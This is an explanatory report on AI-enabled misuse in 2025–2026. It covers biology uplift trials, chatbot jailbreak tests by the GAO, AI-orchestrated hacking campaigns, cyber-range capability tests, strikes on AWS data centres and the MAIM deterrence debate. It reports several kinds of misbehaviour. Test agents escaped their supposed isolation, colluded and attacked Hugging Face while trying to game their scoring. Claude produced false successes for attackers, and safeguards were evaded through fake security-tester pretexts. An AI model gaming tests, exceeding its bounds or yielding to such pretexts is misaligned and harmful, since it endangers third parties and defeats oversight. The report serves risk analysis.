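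The best experiment on beginners comes from biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

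Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome, so the models made no detectable difference to it. They did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. It also got further through nearly all of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

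Much of the difficulty came from tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what a procedure looks like when done correctly. The models also often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and beginners would have had trouble noticing. People who used the models more did not do better on the cell task.

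The trial is weaker evidence of no effect than its headline figures suggest. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It is stronger evidence against a very large effect, at least for those models and for people with that much training in using them.

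The models are also old. The best available when the study began were systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before it ended. Trials with people are bound to lag behind new models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial in medical research on language models tested one released 21 months earlier, so Hong and colleagues were quick by comparison. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a later study in which beginners using models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. That supports the view that models help far more with analysis than with laboratory work, but it doesn't show how newer models would do there.

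Developers have only begun to test whether models can replace these specialists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which the AI company Reflection compared beginners who used its Beam model with others who used Kimi K3. The participants only wrote plans, which nobody tried in a laboratory, and the study was too small for statistically significant results. Reflection says its laboratory trials with more capable models are at an early stage.

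The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported a more alarming result in November 2026. That spring, its investigators had posed as ordinary users and got information for planning attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, within 12 hours in each case. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the GAO considered the plans "largely viable". But the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so they were not typical beginners. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds that some answers contained mistakes, such as inaccurate maps, and that the GAO did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary web search. The test shows that the chatbots' safeguards failed, but it does not measure how much a chatbot would help an attacker.

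### Materials, manufacture and testing

Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's technology audits, pointed out that a chatbot can't go to the store for you, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. The trial by Hong and colleagues didn't test whether people could get materials and equipment. Its participants, 5 or 6 percent of whom finished, worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose materials from a stock list. A beginner working alone would have to find, buy and set up much of this.

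Armed groups that want to build missiles are short of parts and workshops. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, reported that the Houthis were trying to make advanced medium-range ballistic missiles with parts shipped from China, according to the Korea Times. The Saudi-led coalition said it had destroyed 127 Houthi weapons stores and launch platforms. A model cannot replace the parts or the stores. Anthropic expects material constraints to keep limiting many of the groups that gain expertise from models.

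Testing is slow for a similar reason. In Anthropic's simulation, a failed launch used up only one of the model's 12 attempts, and the model received complete data on what had gone wrong. The Yemeni cell lost a real rocket, may have recovered only fragments and had to work out the cause from whatever its instruments had recorded. Simulation can reduce the number of launches a group needs, so the cell's own simulation tools may be more valuable than any single piece of code. But an accurate simulation depends on measurements from real flights.

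Models can help with the paperwork of buying materials. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for intermediaries in China and Hong Kong that could supply European equipment, and to write enquiries that concealed the Russian customer. The manager also automated price comparisons for tenders of about 40 items each, which would otherwise take up a clerk's time. Anthropic found the case hard to detect because each request looked like ordinary business correspondence. A supplier still had to agree to sell the goods, and the goods had to pass through customs. Anthropic's account does not establish how many of them reached Russia.

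## How do models change hacking, extortion and fraud?

A model can do much more of the work in hacking than in weapons engineering, because hacking requires no physical parts, workshop or customs clearance. An AI agent can write a program, run it against the target, read the result seconds later and try again.

Most intrusions go through the same stages, whoever is behind them. Attackers pick a target and find out which of its systems they can reach from the internet. They look for a way in, such as a stolen password or a flaw the owner has not yet repaired. Once inside, they gather more passwords and spread from machine to machine (security staff call this lateral movement) until they reach valuable data. Then they copy it and either keep quiet or demand money.

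### What agents do and what people still decide

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code for nearly all of these stages. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

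Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, allowed the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to use it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, Claude worked in a victim's database for two to six hours, while the operator worked for five to twenty minutes. At those rates, one person could in theory run 18 to 30 of these tasks at once.

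In practice the operators needed more time because they had to check everything Claude produced. Its output often included false successes, such as passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. It also estimated Claude's share of the work from its own logs, which don't include what the operators did without Claude.

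The division of labour was similar in the cases Anthropic published a year later. Agents carried out or coordinated most of the operations, while people still chose the victims, reviewed the agents' findings and decided how to make money from them. More autonomy did not always mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

### Spies and extortionists

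The Russian group that stole the drone vision software went after more than 20 organisations, mostly ministries, defence bodies, embassies and arms companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Agents set up the group's phishing websites, sent messages meant to trick people into giving up access, watched for victims who had responded and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material. A person chose each target and otherwise mostly refined the agents' instructions. The group also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach Ukrainian officials and drone makers while they travelled.

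ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals customer data and threatens to publish it. One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys left in the code. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took the data of about 200 of its customers. It also copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In a third case, attackers used one developer's stolen token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

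| | Suspected Chinese state group | Russian espionage group | ShinyHunters affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Intelligence | Intelligence, above all on Ukraine and drones | Money |
| Victims | About 30, chosen in advance | More than 20, chosen in advance | Mostly whoever had left a key or a flaw exposed |
| Tools | Mostly free security-testing programs, linked by custom software | Its own malware for computers and phones, and a phishing platform | Scanners for leaked passwords, different for each affiliate |
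| Known results | A handful of break-ins | Mail from at least eight organisations, and the drone software | More than a terabyte from one company, access to an airline's passenger records |

### Does sophistication still show who is behind an attack?

For decades, investigators attributed sophisticated intrusions to states and crude ones to amateurs or petty criminals, as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains. A state could pay teams to scout targets, write tools and read stolen files. Anthropic argues that AI agents now do this work for anyone, so sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

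The three cases support part of this claim. Speed and the number of simultaneous victims no longer distinguish a state from a gang, since the extortionists were at least as fast as the spies. The Chinese group used tools that any criminal can download. But the Russian group still looked like a state service. It maintained its own malware for several kinds of device, and its hotel scheme took patience and had no obvious way to make money. Anthropic identified the group by its methods and targets. Carelessness also remains a clue, as when the French-speaking affiliate exposed his server's address and several of his passwords.

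A group in Changsha, in central China, is harder to classify. It had Claude search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock, and one search turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Two members were undergraduates, which seems to support Anthropic's view, but one of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, so he was not a beginner.

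ARTEX is a free program that an engineer released in July 2026 for companies to test their own security. It directs a team of agents and works with almost any model. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security company CrowdStrike found a Chinese espionage group using it, that Microsoft traced another ARTEX campaign to a China-aligned group, and that South Korean police arrested seven people who had mostly used ARTEX to steal about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations. An investigator who finds traces of ARTEX therefore learns little about who used it. The evidence on ARTEX is stronger than Anthropic's cases because it comes from two companies and a police force that don't depend on Anthropic's logs.

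Security people still disagree about how much skill an attacker needs. The FBI said the AI hacking tool ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. In *Threat actor leverages AI to breach FortiGate devices*, Arete, a firm that helps companies after break-ins, concluded from an earlier campaign that AI adds efficiency but does not replace technical skill. Both may be right, because the skill needed may depend on the victim's defenses. The South Korean financial institutions that ARTEX users broke into lacked basic protections such as a second login step, according to International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*.

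Identifying attackers may become a job for whoever runs the model they use. Anthropic could read its users' instructions, see what language they wrote in and follow them from one victim to the next, while each victim saw only its own break-in. Attackers can avoid leaving this evidence by running an open-weight model themselves, or use a stolen API key to make their requests look like the owner's.

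Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open models, although nobody had ordered the attack. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been putting through a hacking test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. Agents in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also took action against real people that month, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) counts this among several such incidents across the sector. Once an attack's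 sophistication no longer helps identify the attacker, investigators must rely on other clues, such as motive, and these cases make those clues less reliable too. An investigator who asked which state or gang had a reason to attack Hugging Face would have gone wrong, because no person had chosen the target. Only the records of the company running the agents could settle who was responsible, and OpenAI took more than a week to find the answer in its records.

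### What 832 banned accounts can show

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic looked for a link between skill and danger in a larger set of cases, 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that added up points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage.

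Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Two-thirds (560) had it help with malware, and only 54 used it for lateral movement inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), explaining about 8 percent of the variation. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second.

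That increase may reflect better detection by Anthropic as much as a change in what hackers do. The study covers only Claude users whom Anthropic caught and who left enough detail for the three researchers to classify. If Anthropic's chance of catching a high-risk account, relative to a low-risk one, had grown about two and a half times, the share would have gone from 33 to 56 percent without any change in what attackers did. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but point out that more accounts were being used to get help inside networks that attackers had already entered.

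The weak link between skill and risk may partly reflect the sample, since Anthropic had banned all 832 accounts and leaving out harmless users tends to weaken any correlation. The researchers also judged skill from what people did with Claude, which can make a beginner look competent. The finding that lateral movement marks out the most dangerous accounts is partly circular, because that activity counts heavily toward the score. The study is better evidence of what people ask Claude for than of how dangerous hackers in general have become.

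### What the crime figures measure

The FBI first reported losses from AI-assisted crime in its figures for 2025. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the bureau received over 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Investment scams made up $632 million of this, about 7 percent of the $8.6 billion that people reported losing to investment scams of all kinds.

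Victims reported these losses, so the figures are more reliable than most in this field, but they don't measure AI's effect. The FBI thinks the total may be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages. But many of the scams that did use AI might have worked without it.

Other official and insurance figures don't separate cases involving AI from those without it. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2025 found ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, in 44 percent of the breaches it studied. Half of the payments were below $115,000, and 64 percent of victims refused to pay. Verizon's 2026 edition includes some of the results from the 832 accounts, so it isn't an independent check on them. Coalition, an American cyber insurer, traced 60 percent of its 2024 claims to hijacked email accounts and misdirected payments.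 Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime described online fraud as increasingly driven by AI, a judgement based on police work rather than a count of losses.

Deepfakes, fake video or audio of real people, have caused some very large individual losses. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. Amazon has since reported that attackers used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. These cases show that the method works but not how often criminals use it.

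Estimates from security companies need more caution, because these companies sell protection against the threats they count. Flashpoint found more than 22 million posts about criminal AI toolkits in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). A post can be an advertisement, a question or a copy of another post, so the number measures interest at best. Attempted attacks are also easily misreported as successful ones. iAfrica reports that the Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine, whereas The Vanguard USA reports that the same group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. In an attack through ConnectWise, whose software IT firms use to manage their clients' systems, the attackers tried to reach more than 2,250 customers. The security company Huntress has identified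 at least 162 that they compromised, about 7 percent.

### What the models can do in tests

AISI measures the models' abilities by letting them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over an entire simulated network, a small and weakly defended one called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. By May it was succeeding in six of ten, and it had also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

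AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. With so few runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 78 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

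Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had the models' safeguards turned off, nobody monitored the network or responded to alarms, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A set-up mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI still calls the results a minimum, since a bigger budget or a human partner could improve them.

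Missing defenders may be the most important of these conditions. The new models seem to have become much better at getting through networks but no better at avoiding detection. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra in September and found that Astra avoided detection in 52 percent of evasion tests, practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100 percent on network attacks and Sol 94 percent. Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, so Irregular's network tests must be much easier. Irregular also reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

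Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised AISI on the test, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A small company with nobody watching its network at night is similar to AISI's simulation in this respect.

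### Why selected defenders got the strongest models first

Models that find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who maintain the software. In a test on 20 serious and recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, GPT-6 Astra found two others that were previously unknown and used them in an attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company is reporting both to the maintainers. Once everyone has installed the repair, attackers can no longer use a flaw, however good their model is. A head start of a few months with such a model can therefore give defenders a lasting benefit.

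Developers have tried to create such a head start by releasing their best hacking models in stages. Anthropic studied Mythos Preview's abilities in Project Glasswing before considering any wider release. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations first. The writer Alex Goryachev reports that the version it then sold to the public refuses advanced offensive work, including demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited, and that a programme called Daybreak loosens these restrictions for vetted defenders. Intertek's *Putting frontier AI to the test* (2026) describes a month of defensive scans that the British government ran with frontier models on the code of nine public bodies.

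Staged access has drawbacks. A small software project that isn't among the selected organisations has to wait for others to find its flaws, and the developer decides who counts as a defender. Restricted models also become targets. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model before its release, all without success.

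The head start ends when open-weight models catch up. AISI found in July that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027.

That forecast could be too early. AISI warned that its measurement can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by closed ones. The gap between open and closed models is also wider in simulated networks than in single tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5.

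Many criminals already use models less capable than Astra. The FBI examined ARTEX installations under attackers' control and found that they mostly ran Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the bureau attributes this to the models being capable enough, cheap, and without noticeable safeguards when the user describes the job as a security test. Restricting the best models does nothing about these attacks. Withdrawing ARTEX did little either. Its author took it offline on 8 October, but in November the security company Check Point still found 1,608 of its control panels open to the internet, according to Shivam in *ARTEX explained*.

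### The race between exploits and patches

When a software company publishes a patch to repair a flaw, it also shows attackers where the flaw was. They then try to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw, before users install the patch. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, put the average time to exploit a flaw at five days for 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. Defenders were much slower. Verizon's 2025 report found that, over a year, organisations fully repaired only 54 percent of the flaws it tracked in firewalls and remote-access equipment, and the median repair took 32 days.

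Suppose attackers with better models need one day instead of five. The table shows what share of systems would still be open to them on each day if organisations installed patches at a steady rate.

| How organisations patch | Open after one day | Open after five days |
|---|---|---|
| 54 percent ever patch, half of those within 32 days | 99% | 94% |
| 54 percent ever patch, half of those within one day | 73% | 48% |
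| All patch, half of them within one day | 50% | 3% |

Faster exploit development does little extra harm to organisations that patch slowly, because attackers already had exploits weeks before they patched. It harms organisations that patch quickly far more, since a routine that used to leave 3 percent of their systems exposed would now leave half. This is why the NCSC now tells organisations to patch within hours instead of days. If half of the remaining unpatched systems got the patch every six hours, about 6 percent would still be exposed after one day.

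Slow organisations are at risk when attackers notice them. Attackers used to ignore most of them because studying an obscure system took a skilled person's time. According to the FBI, ARTEX is particularly good at finding overlooked systems such as supplier portals, old services and employee apps.

The cost of computing hardly limits an extortionist. By Verizon's figures, 36 percent of ransomware victims paid, and a typical payment was $115,000, so an average successful attack would bring in very roughly $41,000. If each attempt cost $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's runs did, one success in about 250 attempts would cover the computing. People still do much of the work of negotiating, collecting the money and hiding it, and this probably limits the number of extortion attempts more than the cost of computing does.

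Defenders can buy the same $168 run and aim it at their own network. They also have the source code, permission to search everywhere and no need to hide. But a defender must close every route a model finds, while an attacker needs only one, and repairs take staff time and sometimes force a company to stop work. AI makes it much cheaper to find flaws and somewhat cheaper to write patches. It helps less with testing a patch on a live system or arranging for a hospital to switch the system off.

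Some organisations can't patch because the manufacturer no longer supports a machine or replacing it would cost too much. The NCSC advises them to take such systems off the internet if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them, and until then to assume that someone may already have broken in. A factory can often cut a machine's outside connection, but this is harder for a public service whose users need to reach the old system online.

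Those organisations depend on noticing an intruder in time. ARTEX generates a lot of detectable activity on a network, so they have a chance, and the Irregular tests suggest that better models have not yet solved this problem for attackers. But in the fastest cases the FBI saw, ARTEX users gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Stopping an attack that fast at night requires someone on duty who can see the alarm and has the authority to disconnect the system.

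## Why are data centres now being attacked?

An armed force can stop a company's computers by hitting the building, without having to break into its network as hackers do. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the US and Israeli air war against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three sites of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre failures, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

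Banks, governments and armies now run much of their work in data centres, which makes them valuable targets, and they are easy to find. "They're on Google Maps," says Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

AWS divides its service into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network. The UAE region had three zones. 404 Media reported that at about 4:30 pm local time, objects hit zone mec1-az2 and started a fire, and firefighters cut the power, including the generators. A second zone, mec1-az3, also failed. In Bahrain, a drone exploded near a site, and one zone there lost power.

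AWS confirmed on 2 March that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities. An internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider, as summarised in Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, instead describes one direct hit and one indirect hit. The direct hit was on a Dubai building, where 14 server racks were out of service and five more were affected. The indirect hit was on another building, which had a small fire. Nineteen racks are a tiny part of a large data centre, so most of the outage probably came from the loss of power and cooling, structural damage and the water used to fight the fire.

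AWS designs a region to survive the loss of one of its zones. This works well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once. If each of three zones had an independent 1 percent chance of being down on a given day, two or more would be down on only 0.03 percent of days. But an attacker can hit several on the same day. A region's zones also typically lie within about 100 kilometres of one another, so weapons that can reach one can reach the others.

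Three large UAE banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions. Careem moved its services to another region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day. Iranian missiles and drones were hitting targets in and around Dubai at the time, which was reason enough to stop flights and trading. It is therefore doubtful that the AWS outage caused the two-day closure of the UAE stock market and stranded tens of thousands of air passengers, as NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* claims.

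A second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS admitted that it could not recover customer data stored only in Bahrain or only in mec1-az2, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had moved by then. Work continued on the other two UAE zones, and AWS promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Renewed fighting has interrupted repairs, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has made importing heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive.

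On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, in retaliation for a US strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation, and Amazon, Bahrain and the United States did not comment. Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so its outage is not evidence of a July strike. ABNA, an Iranian news agency, asserts in *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu* that satellite images confirmed the strike. But *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel on AWS's September update, attributes the loss of the region to the damage in March and April and mentions no July attack.

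### When a shared data centre is a lawful target

The Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted US military work. AWS declined to comment. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that the US government keeps its sensitive work in US-only facilities, though he accepted that some "contractor and non-operational data" might have been affected. The security levels he named, Impact Levels 4 and 5, normally cover sensitive unclassified data, although Tom's Hardware calls the protected work classified.

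The legal test comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified it, but most states regard its main targeting rules as binding on everyone. A building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A shared data centre that meets both conditions is a military objective, even if most of its customers are shops and banks. A data centre that fails either condition is a civilian object, and nobody may attack it.

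An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. It must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects (proportionality). The attacker must also take precautions, including checking what the target is, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and giving a warning if circumstances permit.

To meet the test, the Bahrain building itself has to contribute to military action, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon would not be enough. Holding a contractor's payroll records probably would not count, but running software that directs air operations would. Nothing public shows that the site did that kind of military work, and an attacker can seldom know, because the outside of a cloud building doesn't reveal its customers. The required advantage may be even harder to establish, because if Careem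 could leave in one night, a military customer with a copy of its data elsewhere might lose only a few hours.

Proportionality is difficult to apply to a cloud site because much of the harm occurs elsewhere. A day without banking is usually an inconvenience, which lawyers don't weigh like deaths or destroyed property, but losing a hospital's records could kill patients. Lawyers have not settled whether the permanent loss of customers' data counts as damage in itself. The Tallinn Manual, the best-known study of how the laws of war apply to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data is not an "object" in the legal sense. An attacker who follows that view would count the loss of the servers as damage, but not necessarily the loss of the files on them.

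Iran's later threats go well beyond what the test allows. In late March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies as potential targets, and in October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned Gulf governments and funds against giving money, land or energy to AI firms that aid attacks on Iran. Neither investing in such a firm nor warning staff to leave makes an office a military objective.

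Iran would have a better legal argument for attacking a data centre that runs the models behind an enemy's target lists during a war. Such a data centre would probably meet both conditions, although the proportionality rule would still give its civilian customers some protection. Governments may strengthen that argument through their own statements. The US Justice Department, for example, told a court that national security required the data centres in the Mississippi pollution case, and an enemy's lawyers could quote that.

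### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Iran struck ordinary cloud sites during a war. Some strategists expect great powers to threaten data centres for a different reason, to stop a rival from training a model that would let it dominate everyone else. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They named it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

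Their argument starts with superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it could develop new weapons far faster than anyone else and might even defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully, so they would rather sabotage the project than wait. They could, because training needs huge, visible data centres, most laboratories have weak security and the chip supply depends on a few factories. A state that understands this expects rivals to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, so it has less reason to start one.

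The threats escalate from spying and covert interference with a training run, through open cyberattacks, to missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The proposal also asks states to tell one another what would provoke them, to put AI data centres far from cities and to let others see enough to tell a dangerous project from a chatbot service. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM comes before the rival has the feared capability, which makes it more like a preventive strike.

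Many of the critics doubt that a state could recognise the moment to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that new algorithms, unlike chips and data centres, are not visible, and that DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials for this reason. Spies could miss a breakthrough, or mistake a stockpile of chips for an all-out race and cause an unnecessary attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has nothing as unmistakable as a missile launch, and that a country can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

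Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, and that MAIM's inspections and talks would reduce them. Their example of a red line is a large fleet of AI agents that designs the next generation of AI without people. They also think a red line can work without being precise. US generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested this by taking down the power grid. However, a grid failure would probably be easier to notice than such a fleet of AI agents. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt advanced AI development, finds the argument for inspections circular, because a state needs a credible threat to obtain inspections but needs the information they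 provide to know when to carry out the threat.

Another problem is that a rival would find out too late if automated research produced superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines. MIRI would set the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily.

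Another objection is that sabotage may only delay a project. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer can rebuild a destroyed site, move the training elsewhere, spread it over several places or hide it underground. MIRI points out that engineers can return to the last undamaged copy of a model, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 percent of those it could have reached. A delay may not deter anyone who expects to rule the world. If leaders valued dominance at 100 times the project's cost, even a 95 percent chance of sabotage would leave the project worth five times its cost on average, and only a chance above 99 percent would make it worth less than it cost. MIRI acknowledges that real governments dislike such gambles, so a lower chance might be enough to deter them.

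Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier training needs billions of dollars of hardware in buildings too large and hot to bury easily, and that hardening them would take money and time from research. The Gulf strikes support the claim that such buildings are vulnerable, since a few drones disabled parts of a cloud region for more than seven months. The strikes also show that customers with copies elsewhere can carry on. A developer in the middle of a large training run would have more trouble, because it would need another cluster of similar size and few exist. Sabotage would therefore hurt a country with one such cluster much more than a country with several.

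Escalation is probably the most serious objection. An attack on an American data centre could lead to war, perhaps nuclear war, so China might not dare to carry out its threat, and Washington might not believe it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers protected their projects against hacking and covert sabotage, an attacker's only remaining option would be missiles, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. RAND's Iskander Rehman and his colleagues observed that a country that stops voluntarily loses its program just as surely as one that is attacked, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

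Hendrycks and Khoja answer that early, limited sabotage would still slow a rival and signal resolve. They think a rival that hardened its sites and refused to talk would reveal its intentions, and that people will come to regard a bid for superintelligence as an act of war. Most lawyers would currently consider a missile attack on a training run an illegal use of force, since training a model isn't an armed attack. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the political scientist Lonergan (2025) describes claims that AI will transform deterrence as heavily hyped. No government has adopted MAIM as policy, so the disagreement rests on theory and a few war games. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other, which slowed both without stopping either.

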